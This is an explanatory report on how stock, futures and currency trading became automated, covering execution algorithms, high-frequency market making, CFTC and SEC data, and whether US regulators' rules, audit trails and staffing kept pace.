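Established exchanges tended to automate the trading their members cared about least. The Chicago Mercantile Exchange's leaders won approval for an electronic system in 1987 by promising that it would not operate during floor hours unless the members voted for it. Toronto began trading its less active shares by computer in 1977, and Tokyo did the same in 1982. In 1989 Toronto's system covered about half of its listed stocks but only 20% of its volume, according to the SEC staff. Tokyo's covered about 90% of domestic stocks, but the 150 stocks left out accounted for about 75% of the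 volume.

The gap between an exchange's first step and full automation therefore varied greatly. Most of the dates below come from Gorham:

| Exchange | First step | Full automation | Years between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cincinnati | Trials, 1976 | 1980 | 4 |
| Toronto | Matching for quiet stocks, 1977 | About 1997 | 20 |
| Tokyo | System for quieter stocks, 1982 | 1999 | 17 |
| New York | Order routing, 1976 | Automatic access alongside the floor, 2006 | 30 |
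| DTB | Opened as an electronic exchange, 1990 | 1990 | 0 |

The closing of a trading floor is a poor measure of automation. London's share dealers left the floor within weeks of the reforms of October 1986, but they moved to desks where they displayed prices on screens and made deals by telephone. In 1989 only small orders traded automatically. New York, by contrast, still had a working floor after 2007, even though it had automated matching.

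Gorham counts 85 stock exchanges that became fully electronic between 1980 and 2007, with the busiest period from 1995 to 2001. To study whether the change benefited their countries, Jain (2005), in *Financial market design and the equity premium*, collected the dates when the leading exchanges of 120 countries announced electronic trading and when they introduced it. With both dates, Jain could look for an immediate reaction in share prices as well as a lasting change in the equity premium, the extra return that investors demand for holding shares instead of something safe.

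Nobody can observe that premium directly, so Jain estimated it, in part with dividend growth models. In the simplest version:

required return = next year's dividend ÷ share price + yearly dividend growth

If a share costs $100, will pay a $5 dividend next year and raises its dividend by 4% a year, the implied required return is 9%. If the price rises to $104 and the dividends stay the same, the required return falls to about 8.8%. The premium is the required return minus the return on a safe asset.

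Jain found that the premium fell significantly after exchanges automated, especially in emerging markets. A lower premium lets companies raise money more cheaply. Share prices also rose in the short term in response, and trading turnover suggested that liquidity had improved. Jain controlled for risk and economic conditions, but exchanges chose when to automate, and a government that modernises its exchange may be reforming much else at the same time. The evidence that automation helped is therefore more convincing than any exact estimate of the benefit. Jain's findings are compatible with the wider spreads that Hendershott and Moulton found, because they studied an exchange that already had electronic order routing and electronic books.

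### How fast it went, and how much the machine decided

No one appears to have published a continuous series for the automated share of trading in NYSE-listed stocks, but a rough estimate is possible. In January 2005, 20.9% of the volume traded away from the NYSE. If all of that was automatic, along with 15% of the NYSE's own trading (the figure from the first phase of the Hybrid Market), computers would have matched about 33% of the volume just before full automatic access, compared with 7% in 1989.

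On a logistic curve with a ceiling of 100%, that pace implies 40 years to go from 10% to 90%. A careful forecaster in 2006 would have expected automation to reach 90% in about 2032. The SEC described all the registered exchanges as highly automated by 2009. If 90% of volume was automatic by then, going from 10% to 90% at the post-2006 pace would take about four and a half years, nearly nine times as fast. The inputs are crude, but no plausible correction would make the two periods fit one curve. Growth in the slow years was little help in predicting what would happen once the obstacles were gone.

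Autonomy changed much less than uptake, and on some measures it fell. A specialist could hold out for a better price or trade with the firm's own money, and a pit trader could choose whom to deal with. The matching engine has no such discretion, so, unlike with floor trading, anyone with the rules and a complete record of the orders can work out what it should have done.

Exchanges automated the matching of orders in stages. In 1983 the NYSE began automatically executing any order sent through DOT that the specialist had not executed within three minutes. By 1989 specialists on SCOREX had 15 seconds to offer a better price before the system executed the trade at the best quote. After October 2006, customers could trade immediately at the NYSE's quoted price without waiting for a specialist.

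These changes affected what happened to an order after it arrived. Investors still chose what to buy, and traders still chose how much to send, when and at what price. The NYSE floor had about 1,500 workers in May 2010, half as many as a decade earlier, according to the Los Angeles Times' *NYSE trading floor empties out as trading moves to electronic exchanges*. The brokers among them entered their trades on handsets.

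## Algorithmic execution and high-frequency trading

A matching engine only pairs the orders it receives, but two other kinds of program send them. An execution algorithm starts from a decision that a person has made, such as to buy 100,000 shares, and chooses the size, timing and price of the smaller orders that carry it out. A high-frequency trading program trades for its owner's profit rather than to fill a customer's order. It places and cancels orders all day and often holds what it buys for less than a minute. *FX execution algorithms and market functioning* (2020), a Bank for International Settlements study, distinguishes execution algorithms, which only buy or only sell until they finish, from market-making programs, which do both.

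### Splitting an order for 100,000 shares

Suppose a fund wants to buy 100,000 shares in one day at about the average price that everyone else pays. Its execution trader chooses a VWAP algorithm, named after the volume-weighted average price. The program looks up how much of the stock's trading usually takes place at each time of day, and buys in the same proportions. US exchanges are open for thirteen half hours, and trading tends to be heaviest at the start and the end. With invented figures, the schedule might be:

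| Half hour from | Expected share of the day's volume | Shares to buy | Total so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9:30 | 13% | 13,000 | 13,000 |
| 10:00 | 9% | 9,000 | 22,000 |
| 10:30 | 8% | 8,000 | 30,000 |
| 11:00 | 7% | 7,000 | 37,000 |
| 11:30 | 6% | 6,000 | 43,000 |
| 12:00 | 5% | 5,000 | 48,000 |
| 12:30 | 5% | 5,000 | 53,000 |
| 1:00 | 5% | 5,000 | 58,000 |
| 1:30 | 5% | 5,000 | 63,000 |
| 2:00 | 6% | 6,000 | 69,000 |
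| 2:30 | 7% | 7,000 | 76,000 |
| 3:00 | 9% | 9,000 | 85,000 |
| 3:30 | 15% | 15,000 | 100,000 |

If the program uses orders of 500 shares, it needs 26 orders in the first half hour, or one about every 70 seconds. It might start each order by matching the highest price other buyers are offering. If nobody has sold to it after 40 seconds, it cancels that order and pays the sellers' price instead. If several exchanges trade the stock, it also has to choose one.

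Following the market's volume protects the fund from having to guess the price. For each half hour, let *w* be the fraction of the fund's order bought then, *v* the fraction of the market's volume traded then, and *p* the average price. If the fund pays that average price in each half hour:

fund's average price − market's average price = the sum of (*w* − *v*) × *p* over all the half hours

With a perfect volume forecast, *w* equals *v* throughout and the gap is zero, whatever the price does. When the forecast is wrong, a price move can open a gap. Suppose the price is $20.00 until 2:00 and $20.20 afterwards, and half the day's trading takes place after 2:00, but the schedule leaves only 37% of the buying for those hours. The fund then pays $20.074 a share on average, while the market average is $20.10. The fund is $2,600 better off, but only by luck, since it would have been $2,600 worse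 off if the price had fallen by 20 cents instead.

An order for 500 shares every 70 seconds is also easy to notice. The first execution algorithms in foreign exchange had this weakness, according to BIS. A second generation varied the size and timing of orders at random but kept to a fixed schedule, which better pattern-recognition software could still detect. By the mid-2010s, a third generation was using statistical models to adjust to the market as it traded.

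### When the program may react to the price

If the trader allows the program to run up to 10,000 shares ahead of or behind schedule, it may have bought anywhere from 33,000 to 53,000 shares by noon, when the schedule calls for 43,000. The exact number depends on how the price moved that morning, so the instructions alone are no longer enough to predict it.

A currency trader quoted in FX Algo News' *Algos dominate FX execution as sophistication stands out, study finds* (2026) praised a J.P. Morgan algorithm that, when buying, slows down if the price is falling and speeds up if it is rising. This works well if price moves tend to continue, but if they tend to reverse, it would be better to buy more on every dip. The J.P. Morgan approach can also reinforce itself, because buying pushes the price up, which prompts faster buying from every program with a similar rule. BIS regards such loops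 as a continuing risk, even though it finds that execution algorithms help markets work in normal conditions.

A trader who wants to move the price as little as possible has to buy slowly, which leaves more time for the price to move for other reasons. "Pegged" algorithms go furthest in giving up speed to avoid moving the price. They wait at or near the best buying price, follow it as it moves, and may not finish the order. "Sweeping" algorithms take whatever is on offer at several venues, up to a limit price, and can finish within seconds but move the market. BIS calls the conflict between low market impact, low market risk and certainty of completion the "execution trilemma".

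The execution trader's job has therefore shifted from placing orders to choosing an algorithm and its settings, such as the deadline, the worst acceptable price and how aggressively to trade. Some providers that BIS interviewed were giving customers more control, including the ability to change the settings while the algorithm was running. Others were leaving customers fewer decisions. One was considering offering a single algorithm, for which the customer would specify little more than the trade's size and urgency.

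Few of these programs learned as they traded. In 2020, providers used machine learning mostly to tune an algorithm's settings beforehand, partly because they found a learning program's behaviour hard to explain, reproduce and test. Interviews for the FX Algo News article suggest that most investment firms were still only exploring AI for this work in 2025.

### High-frequency market making

A market-making program estimates what a share is worth and offers to buy a little below that price and sell a little above it. For example, if the estimate is $20.00, the program might offer to buy 500 shares at $19.99 and sell 500 at $20.01. An investor sells it 500 shares. To avoid holding these shares, the program lowers both prices by a cent, which attracts buyers and discourages more sellers. Another investor buys the 500 shares at $20.00, and the firm running the program makes $5.

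The firm can lose money when the program's estimate is out of date. Suppose bad news cuts the share's value to $19.90 while the program is still offering to buy at $19.99. If a faster trader sells 500 shares to the program before it can cancel the offer, the firm loses $45, which wipes out the profit from nine successful rounds. The exchange's computer processes messages in the order they arrive, so a thousandth of a second can determine who bears the loss.

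By 2008, high-frequency traders were completing trades in three to seven milliseconds, according to the SEC Historical Society. A person who takes a quarter of a second to react cannot compete, because the reaction alone takes at least 35 times as long as the trade. In 2010 the New York Stock Exchange's owner opened a data centre in Mahwah, New Jersey, where firms paid to keep their computers a few feet from the matching engines.

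A specialist on the old floor chose each quote, whereas the people who run a market-making program choose the numbers in its rules. In the example, they would set the one-cent margin, the 500-share order size and the one-cent adjustment, along with the largest holding allowed and the loss at which trading must stop. They can change any of these during the day, but they cannot review individual orders. An error in one setting therefore affects every order until someone notices it or an automatic limit stops the program.

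### Counting automated orders in US futures

The best measurements of these programs come from futures markets, because CME Group, which owns the main Chicago and New York futures exchanges, requires every electronic order to be marked as manual or automated. An order for ten gold contracts otherwise looks the same whether a person typed it or a program generated it, so without this label the CFTC's staff would have had to infer automation from how each account behaved. The label has been compulsory in CME's messaging system since June 2011, according to CME Group's *Manual/Automated Trading Indicator (FIX Tag 1028)* (2019), and the first regulatory notice about it dates from September 2012.

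The label defines "automated" broadly, as any order that a computer generates or routes without human intervention. If a person types in an order and an execution algorithm then splits it, all the pieces count as automated. An order is manual only if a person enters it directly and all of it goes straight to the matching engine. The label therefore groups execution algorithms with high-frequency trading, and it does not record who decided to trade. It also depends on firms filling it in correctly, and CME Group expects the brokers that guarantee their trades to check this.

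Haynes and Roberts (2019), who worked in the office of the CFTC's chief economist, used these labels in *Automated Trading in Futures Markets* to compare two periods of two years each. They sorted all the volume on CME Group's exchanges into automated, manual and non-electronic trading. Non-electronic trading consists of trades in the pits and large trades that two parties arrange privately. The final column below applies the logistic formula with a ceiling of 100%, treating each two-year average as the value at the middle of its period.

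| Futures on | Automated, Nov 2014–Oct 2016 | Automated, Nov 2016–Oct 2018 | Implied years from 10% to 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metals | 54.1% | 67.6% | 15 |
| Energy | 57.5% | 66.5% | 23 |
| Farm products | 48.5% | 55.5% | 31 |
| Interest rates | 66.8% | 71.2% | 43 |
| Currencies | 82.7% | 84.4% | About 70 |
| Share indices | 71.6% | 73.7% | 83 |

Automated currency trading must have grown much faster at some point than that 70-year curve implies, then slowed as its share approached a ceiling below 100%. On that curve, programs would have handled 10% of the trading in about 1955, fourteen years before the first electronic trading systems. With a ceiling of 87%, for example, the same two readings imply about 17 years, close to the figure for metals, so it would be a mistake to conclude that currency traders adopted automation almost five times as slowly as metals traders.

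Spread trades help to explain why such a ceiling might exist. In a spread trade, a trader buys one contract and sells a related one, for instance to replace an expiring future with a later one. In the main S&P 500 future, programs handled 77% of ordinary trading but only 32% of spread trading. In farm products, automation had reached only about half the volume and was still growing half as fast as in metals. That could mean a low ceiling or slower change, and two readings are too few to tell which.

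Markets Media (2017) reported that farmers and ranchers thought automated trading was making futures less useful to them. After CME Group closed most of its futures pits in July 2015, the cost of trading appeared to rise for livestock futures and fall for US Treasury futures, according to a study summarised in the CFTC's *Research Papers*.

Automated trading can also lose share while its volume grows. In the Nasdaq 100 future, its share fell from 77.1% to 74.0% while total volume rose from 134 million contracts to 176 million. Automated volume therefore grew by about 26%, and manual volume by about 50%.

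Haynes and Roberts counted the two sides of each trade separately. In crude oil, programs did 69.4% of the buying and selling but were on at least one side of trades making up 88.9% of the volume.

Their data also give some idea of how much of this activity was very fast trading. They classed an account as large on any day when it made up at least 0.5% of a product's volume. Automated buying and selling that cancelled out within a minute made up about 65% of large accounts' volume in the S&P 500 future, but only 19% in Eurodollar futures (contracts on short-term interest rates). Programs handled about 70% of the volume in each market. An overseer can therefore have much less time to react in one market than in another that is equally automated.

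Another official figure is slightly higher. In November 2015, midway through the first period, the CFTC's chairman said that more than 70% of futures trading was automated. *Statement of Chairman Timothy Massad Regarding Proposed Rule on Automated Trading* (Massad, 2015) does not explain how this figure was calculated. Haynes and Roberts's groups add up to about 65% for that period, or 68% without the non-electronic trades, and to 70% for the next.

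The CFTC (2019) published a second staff study the day after Haynes and Roberts's, covering 30 contracts from January 2013 to December 2018. Gizmodo's *The Vast Majority of All Futures Trading Is Now Automated* cited the second study for automated shares of 91% in currency futures and more than two-thirds in livestock, compared with Haynes and Roberts's 84.4% and 59.5%. The second study found that automated orders were smaller than manual ones, so the automated share is larger when counting orders or trades than when counting contracts, which probably explains part of the difference. Using the latest year rather than a two-year average would also raise the share.

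### High-frequency trading in shares

The familiar estimates for shares don't rest on a comparable label. High-frequency trading has no precise legal or regulatory definition in the United States, as the Congressional Research Service's *High-Frequency Trading* (2014) noted. The SEC Historical Society puts it at about 50% of US trades in 2009. The research firm TABB Group estimated 61% of shares traded that year and 51% around 2012, according to WatersTechnology's *The Industry Needs to Come Together on Policing Itself*, which also cited an Australian newspaper's figure of 70% from the same week. A later WatersTechnology article gives just over half for the United States and between 24% and 43% for Europe. The newest US figure, from Markets Media's *How U.S. Liquidity Is Being Redefined*, is close to 45% in 2025 and includes all non-bank market makers.

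The European range is probably so wide because the estimates define high-frequency trading differently. One method is to add up the trading of firms whose main business is high-frequency trading, but this leaves out banks with fast trading desks. Another is to look for orders that the sender changes or cancels almost immediately. This includes those banks, but also pension funds whose execution algorithms revise orders quickly.

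Despite these problems, the American estimates show no sign of growth since 2009, and arithmetic gives a reason to expect a plateau near one half. If a high-frequency firm stood between every pair of investors, buying from one and selling to the other, each share would trade twice, with the firm on one side each time. High-frequency firms would then do half of all the buying and selling. They could exceed half only by also trading with one another.

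Investors also use execution algorithms, so the rest of the market is not necessarily manual either. Coalition Greenwich (2021), a research firm, found that the most popular type in US shares in 2020 was "implementation shortfall", which made up 20% of algorithmic volume, up from 18% a year earlier. These algorithms are designed to trade close to the price at the moment the order arrived, with some discretion to speed up or slow down as conditions change.

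### Execution algorithms in foreign exchange

Currency traders adopted execution algorithms in the early 2000s, some years after share traders. BIS estimates that by 2020 these programs handled 10–20% of "spot" trading (the direct exchange of one currency for another), or $200–400 billion a day. BIS also surveyed 70 large market participants. Roughly half of the institutions used execution algorithms, and those users put about 32% of their currency trading through them. If users and non-users traded equal amounts, programs would handle about 16% of the total. This is within the range of the market-wide estimate, although the sample leaned towards firms with a lot of electronic trading.

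Most of the programs were still simple in the years before the survey. Almost half of providers' algorithmic volume in 2018 went through time-sliced algorithms, which divide an order evenly over a period, though at the largest banks only about a quarter did. Five of fifteen central banks surveyed used execution algorithms, all with people watching the trades, and one used them for almost 90% of its currency trading.

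Newer evidence suggests heavier use of algorithms but gives no new market share. Crisil Coalition Greenwich interviewed 113 investment professionals between March and December 2025, and some said that algorithms now handled "upwards of 90% of volume", FX Algo News reported. The firm's analyst also saw a clear move from fixed schedules to adaptive programs. The 90% figure covers only certain trading desks, so it can't be used as an estimate for the whole market. BIS's *The FX trade execution landscape* (2025) found that electronic trading made up 59% of all currency trading in April 2025, virtually the same as three years earlier. That figure includes trades that people make by clicking on a price, and it covers currency derivatives, many of which still trade by voice. If algorithms' share grew much in those three years, they probably mainly replaced people who were already trading on screens.

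### Automation and volatility

The CFTC's second study also examined whether futures prices became more volatile as automation increased. Automation rose every year from 2013 to 2018, but the volatility of end-of-day prices did not follow the same trend. This is some evidence against the idea that automation generally makes prices more volatile, but it is limited because volatility also depends on wars, harvests and interest rates, and nobody knows how volatile these markets would have been with less automation.

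The Hedge Fund Law Report's *CFTC Finds Increasing Use of Automated Orders for Futures Contracts* observed that the study concerned long-term effects rather than movements within the day. If a price closes at $100 on Monday, drops to $92 on Tuesday afternoon and recovers to close at $99.90, end-of-day data show a fall of 0.1%, but someone who sold at the bottom lost 8%. The crash of May 2010 happened within a single day, and fast programs seem most likely to cause this kind of harm.

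An earlier study published by the CFTC (2018) did examine sharp moves within the day, using 2.2 billion transactions in 16 futures contracts from 2012 to 2017. It found that these moves did not become consistently more frequent or more intense. This is more relevant to the fear of sudden crashes, but it does not show whether programs made any particular fall worse. The SEC's *Staff Report on Algorithmic Trading in U.S. Capital Markets* (2020) concluded that algorithmic trading had improved many measures of market quality in normal conditions, but that some types may worsen periods of unusual stress. Currency traders used execution algorithms much more in March 2020, when the pandemic made prices swing more than they had in years. The BIS found no early sign that the programs had performed badly, but warned against drawing conclusions about all market conditions from that one episode.

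## Whether supervisors kept pace with automated trading

The SEC proposed a rule for computerised trading systems in 1969, the year the first ones opened, and adopted one 29 years later. In 2012 it ordered the exchanges to build a single record of every share and option order, and they finished in 2024. American supervisors anticipated automated trading but took decades to get the rules and data they wanted. It is harder to judge whether their staffing kept pace, because exchanges and brokers have always done much of the daily checking.

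### Trading systems outside the exchanges

Instinet operated like an exchange but was licensed as a broker. Under the 1934 law, an exchange was expected to have members, write rules for them and discipline them, which did not fit a company that rented out trading terminals. In 1969 the SEC proposed making operators of such systems file a plan for its approval, but it withdrew the proposal in 1975, when Congress rewrote the law on share markets. The SEC tried again in 1989, and in 1994 it settled for making operators keep records and file reports. In the meantime, its staff dealt with new systems one at a time, writing to operators' lawyers that they would not recommend action against the operators for failing to register as exchanges.

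SEC staff knew too much about automated trading in 1989 for ignorance to explain the delay. They could list the country's automated systems with their launch dates, order limits and shares of trading. They knew that Instinet connected more than 150 financial institutions with over 200 brokers, market makers and specialists, and that 178 of its terminals belonged to specialists on the exchanges. But waiting was defensible, because Instinet handled under 3% of volume and the duties of a full exchange might have put it out of business.

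It became less so in the 1990s. According to the SEC, Instinet and similar systems handled about 13% of Nasdaq volume in 1993 and more than 20% of Nasdaq orders in 1998, although only about 4% of orders in exchange-listed shares. Nasdaq dealers also offered one another better prices on Instinet than they showed the public, until the SEC restricted the practice in 1997.

Regulation ATS (for "alternative trading systems"), which the SEC adopted in December 1998, let operators register either as exchanges or as brokers with duties that grew with their market share. A small system had to notify the SEC and keep records. One that reached 5% of a stock's volume had to let the public see and trade at the best prices it showed its customers, and at 20% it also had to give traders fair access and test its computers' capacity. Thresholds like these let a regulator write the rule before anyone knows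 how large the new systems will become. The SEC could have used them much earlier, because the idea didn't depend on the technology of 1998.

### Exchanges' own computers

In the crash of October 1987, the exchanges' order systems could not handle the volume. The SEC responded in November 1989 with its automation review policy, which asked exchanges and clearing houses to estimate the capacity they needed, test their systems under stress and have independent reviewers check them. A second statement in 1991 asked them to report outages and major changes, but compliance with both was voluntary.

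The SEC adopted the binding version, Regulation SCI ("systems compliance and integrity"), in November 2014, after software faults disrupted two prominent initial public offerings in 2012. It applied to about 44 organisations, including the largest alternative trading systems. They must tell the SEC promptly about serious failures, test their backups, and plan to restore critical services within two hours.

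Supervisors lagged by 25 years if only the binding rule counts. If the earlier voluntary reviews count fully, there was no lag, because they began when automatic systems executed only 7% of the share volume in NYSE-listed companies. The reviews deserve some credit, because an exchange earns no fees while its computers are down and so wants them working as much as the SEC does. But an exchange has much less reason to volunteer the details of a failure, and the binding rule added most in that area. Neither the reviews nor the rule covered the computers of ordinary brokers and trading firms. In 2023 the SEC proposed extending the rule to the largest brokers, but it withdrew the proposal in 2025.

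### Regulation AT and the fight over source code

The CFTC tried to regulate the trading firms themselves. Its Regulation AT ("automated trading"), proposed in November 2015, was aimed at firms that traded futures for their own profit through direct electronic access, which lets orders reach the exchange without first passing through a broker's systems. Massad, then the agency's chairman, said that traders with such access who were not registered with the CFTC did roughly 35% of US futures trading. The agency's powers over these traders were weak because they were not registered.

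The firms objected to the cost, to the number of businesses the proposal would cover and, above all, to its treatment of source code, the instructions that make up a trading program. The CFTC (2016) made concessions on each point in a revised version. In June 2020, under new leadership, it withdrew the proposal and put forward three general principles for exchanges instead. These took effect in January 2021.

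| | 2015 proposal | 2016 revision | 2020 principles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trading firms covered | Any size | About 120, chosen by volume | None directly |
| Who checks orders before they trade | Trading firm, its broker and the exchange | Trading firm or its broker, and the exchange | The exchange |
| Source code | Firms keep it, open to inspection like other records | Firms keep it; access by subpoena or a decision of the commissioners | No provision |
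| Reporting | Annual compliance reports | Annual certification | Exchanges report significant disruptions |

Order records show what a trading program did, but its code can show what it would have done in other conditions, and sometimes what its owner intended. In November 2015 a jury convicted Michael Coscia, a futures trader, of spoofing, which means misleading others about demand by placing orders one intends to cancel. The programmer who built Coscia's software testified about its purpose. That testimony supports the CFTC's view that a program's design matters, but it also supports opponents of Regulation AT, because prosecutors obtained it without the rule.

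A trading firm's code is often its most valuable secret, and a leak from a government computer could ruin the firm. A firm can also contest a subpoena in court. The CFTC replied that critics may have misread its 2015 proposal, since the agency never meant to collect everyone's code routinely. It offered a compromise that would allow access by a vote of the commissioners, but J. Christopher Giancarlo, a commissioner, objected that the agency could still obtain code without a subpoena. Giancarlo took over as head of the agency in January 2017, and the proposal went no further.

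The CFTC's retreat on firm size is easier to criticise. Its volume threshold leaves out firms that trade less, although Massad had argued that a faulty algorithm at one firm could cause serious trouble whatever the firm's size. The CFTC adopted the threshold because some commenters expected the original version to force thousands of people to register.

Supporters of the 2020 principles argued that detailed rules on technology go out of date quickly, and that exchanges are best placed to design the controls because they see every order. Dissenting commissioners answered that the principles required little that exchanges were not already doing and let them decide what was reasonable. Massad had conceded that many larger firms already followed most of the practices in the 2015 proposal. The value of a binding rule therefore depended on how many smaller firms did not follow them, and the CFTC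 could not easily find this out for firms that had never registered with it.

The European Union went ahead with rules much like the ones the CFTC abandoned. MiFID II, its main law on financial markets, has applied since January 2018. High-frequency traders need a licence. Firms that use trading algorithms must notify their regulator, test the algorithms, assess their own controls every year and be able to cancel all their orders at once. A regulator can demand a description of a firm's strategies and limits, which is less intrusive than taking the code and probably more useful to an examiner who is not a programmer. Order records also show which algorithm made a decision, whereas the label on American futures orders only shows whether an order was automated or manual. But Europe was also late, as high-frequency trading already made up at least 24% of its share trading in 2013.

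### What the consolidated audit trail records

For decades the SEC investigated trading by sending brokers questionnaires on blue paper. Electronic "blue sheets" replaced the questionnaires in the late 1980s and are still in use. They cover only completed trades, which makes them nearly useless for detecting spoofing. Suppose a trader who wants to sell 1,000 shares enters orders to buy 50,000, waits for other traders' programs to raise their prices, sells the 1,000 and cancels the buy orders. The blue sheets would show the sale but not the cancelled orders.

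The consolidated audit trail, or CAT, records the history of every order in US shares and listed options. The SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026) explains that brokers and exchanges report each time they receive, route, change, cancel or execute an order. Suppose a fund asks a broker to buy 10,000 shares. The broker sends 6,000 to one exchange, which fills them all, and 4,000 to another, which fills 1,000 before the broker cancels the rest. That takes at least eight reports from three organisations, each with its own reference number. The system links the numbers under a single identifier, so an investigator can follow the order from the fund's request through every execution and cancellation. The CAT does not cover futures, which the CFTC regulates, so nobody can follow a strategy across both markets in one database.

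### Why it took until 2024

The SEC ordered the creation of the Consolidated Audit Trail in 2012. *Comment Letter SEC Consolidated Audit Trail* (2026), by Better Markets, a group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, traces the decision to the sudden crash of 6 May 2010, which regulators at first could not explain. The SEC told the exchanges and FINRA to design the system together, operate it and arrange its funding.

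These organisations compete with one another and stood to pay for a system that would help the SEC police them. The SEC approved their plan only in 2016. The contractor they picked missed the first deadline, in November 2017, and they replaced it with FINRA in 2019. Brokers began reporting in stages in 2020, and the exchanges declared the system complete in July 2024. *It's Time for the SEC to Take Direct Control of the CAT*, by SIFMA, the securities industry's main trade group, blames flawed governance for insular decisions and large cost overruns. SIFMA has an interest in making this complaint because brokers had ended up paying much of the bill, but the record is consistent with it.

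Critics of the CAT most often quote its running cost. In 2016 the SEC expected this to be about $55.8 million a year, but the exchanges' first budget for 2025 was over $248 million, 4.4 times as much. The amount of data exceeded the plan by even more. Planners had allowed for 14.6 trillion records a year, and the system took in 154 trillion in 2024, more than ten times as many. These later figures work out at about $1.60 per million records, compared with the expected $3.80. The total cost still far exceeded the estimate because nobody had foreseen how many messages the market's computers would send.

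Options quotes grew the most, from 8.8 billion on a typical day in January 2017 to 243.8 billion in March 2025, according to SEC staff. That is about 50% a year, nearly all of it from programs that revise their prices whenever the underlying share moves. Another quote costs a market maker almost nothing, but the supervisor has to collect, link and store it.

### Its legal and financial position in 2026

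Citadel Securities, one of the largest market makers, and the American Securities Association, a trade group, went to court over who should pay for the Consolidated Audit Trail. In July 2025 a federal appeals court struck down the 2023 funding arrangement but left the trail itself intact, according to Sidley's *Eleventh Circuit Vacates SEC's 2023 Funding Order for the Consolidated Audit Trail* (2025). The SEC had not adequately justified letting exchanges pass their share of the cost on to brokers, according to FindKnowDo's *SEC Adopts Two-Year Interim CAT Funding Model*. Under the interim model of March 2026, the exchange, the buyer's broker and the seller's broker each pay a third. Citadel Securities and the association have also sued over that model. A separate case in Texas, which a court had paused until July 2026, disputes the SEC's authority to order the trail at all.

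Cuts brought the 2026 budget down to about $156 million. The SEC also permanently removed customers' names, addresses and other personal details in January 2026. An investigator can still follow one customer's trading across brokers through an anonymous code, but has to ask a broker who the customer is. Removing the details slows investigations somewhat, but it also removes much of the risk that a hacker could steal millions of investors' identities.

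On 20 November 2026 the SEC proposed to take over the CAT and pay for it with money from Congress. Brokers and exchanges would continue to supply substantially the same information, Randall (2026) reports in *SEC proposes overhaul of Consolidated Audit Trail to cut costs*. FINRA, Citadel, Nasdaq and SIFMA had all supported public funding, according to Legis1's *SEC Proposes Taking Control of Trade Data* (2026). Comments are due by 25 January 2027. The plan would end the dispute over fees but make the system depend on Congress's annual budget. The CAT's 2026 cost equals about 8% of the $1.9 billion the SEC requested for the whole agency for fiscal 2027.

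The proposal would also require most firms' clocks to be within 50 milliseconds of official time. Two compliant clocks could therefore be 100 milliseconds apart, long enough for a fast trader to complete at least fourteen trades one after another, so records from two brokers may not show which acted first. MiFID II requires high-frequency traders' clocks to be within 0.1 milliseconds, a standard 500 times as strict.

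### Staff and software

Staffing has followed politics and budgets more closely than trading volume.

| | SEC staff | CFTC staff |
|---|---|---|
| 2005 | About 3,850 | – |
| 2007 | About 3,470 | 437 |
| 2024 | More than 5,000 | 708 |
| 2025 | More than 4,500 | – |
| 2026 | About 4,020 | About 543 |
| Request for 2027 | 4,177 | 650 |

The SEC's recent figures come from Chief Investment Officer's *Proposed Federal Budget for Fiscal 2027 Would Cut Staff, Funds*, and the 2026 number is calculated from its statement that the request is a 3.8% increase. The CFTC's 2007 count comes from *The facts speak* (2026), by the head of FIA, the futures industry's trade group. The CFTC's 2024 and 2026 counts come from *CFTC Turns to AI as Staff Shrinks, Commodities Trading Evolves*. Some of these figures are headcounts and others are full-time equivalents, so small differences mean little.

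Between 2005 and 2009, the number of daily trades in NYSE-listed stocks rose 7.6 times while the SEC's staff shrank slightly, leaving about eight times as many trades per employee. That ratio exaggerates the problem, since many SEC employees review company accounts or examine investment advisers and never look at trades. Even so, the SEC does not appear to have kept pace with a market that had just been rebuilt around computers. It hired more people after the financial crisis, and its staff in 2024 was about 30% larger than in 2005.

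Much of that increase has since disappeared. About 18% of SEC employees left in fiscal 2025, most of them in exchange for a voluntary departure payment, according to Congress's audit office (GAO, 2026). The CFTC has lost 23% of its staff since 2024 while its work has grown. The number of exchanges it oversees rose from 18 to 23 in a single year, according to Roll Call's *CFTC bucks trend seeks more money from Congress and proposes fees* (2026), and it is preparing for a larger role in digital assets. Its budget has almost quadrupled since 2007, without adjusting for inflation, but its staff has grown by only about a quarter.

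Enforcement has taken some of the heaviest cuts. Digital Today reports that the number of CFTC enforcement lawyers in Chicago, the centre of American futures trading, fell from twenty to zero. A letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026) links the cuts to a steep fall in cases from the 58 the agency brought in fiscal 2024. The number of cases is a better measure of enforcement activity here than the money recovered, because one judgment against the failed crypto exchange FTX accounted for $12.7 billion of that year's $17.1 billion.

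Michael Selig, the CFTC's chairman, says that automation and AI have offset the agency's staff losses. That is plausible for screening trades. In 2013 the SEC started using MIDAS, a system that collects public quotes and data from exchanges' own feeds. It let a handful of analysts study market-wide patterns that the whole agency had previously been unable to study. But MIDAS cannot follow an order from the customer through to execution. People also have to question traders and take cases to court, so software that finds more suspicious trading can increase the need for lawyers.

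### The case for the supervisors

The SEC helped drive the automation of trading as well as responding to it. In 1975 Congress told it to promote a national market that used new computing and communications, and for the next thirty years it did. By 2001 it had made exchanges quote prices in cents instead of sixteenths of a dollar, which cut the narrowest possible spread on 500 shares from $31.25 to $5. Its Regulation NMS then gave the NYSE a strong reason to automate. Angel, Harris and Spatt found that investors' trading costs fell substantially over the period. Competition and cheaper computers deserve much of the credit, along with the regulators.

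This history is good evidence that regulators understood automation, but it makes their delay in requiring comprehensive trading data look worse. In 2005 the SEC adopted rules that would predictably spread trading across many fast venues, yet it did not order a record covering all of them until 2012.

Private supervisors filled some of that gap. FINRA extended its own audit trail to all exchange-listed shares around 2011 and combined it with data from exchanges that had hired FINRA to watch their markets. CME Group made firms label automated futures orders even though no government rule required it. But FINRA had an audit trail only because the SEC found in 1996 that its predecessor, the dealers' association, had not properly policed Nasdaq dealers, and ordered the association to build one as part of a settlement. Four years later, a similar settlement required the options exchanges to build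 one. Self-regulation worked well when members also wanted a problem fixed, but badly when they were causing it.

Whether supervisors kept pace depends on what they were supposed to do. On ordinary days, investors got cheaper and faster trading under rules that mostly worked, which is what Congress had asked for in 1975. But supervisors almost never had a binding rule or usable records in place by the time automation reached a tenth of a market.

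The table applies that stricter test. The 1993 date for NYSE-listed shares comes from the rough curve between the 1989 and 2005 estimates of automatic trading. Where there is no date for automation reaching 10%, the lag runs from a date when it was clearly above that level, so the lag shown is a minimum.

| What was missing | When automation was common | What filled the gap | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
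| Rule for trading systems outside exchanges | 13% of Nasdaq volume, 1993 | Regulation ATS, in force April 1999 | At least 6 years |
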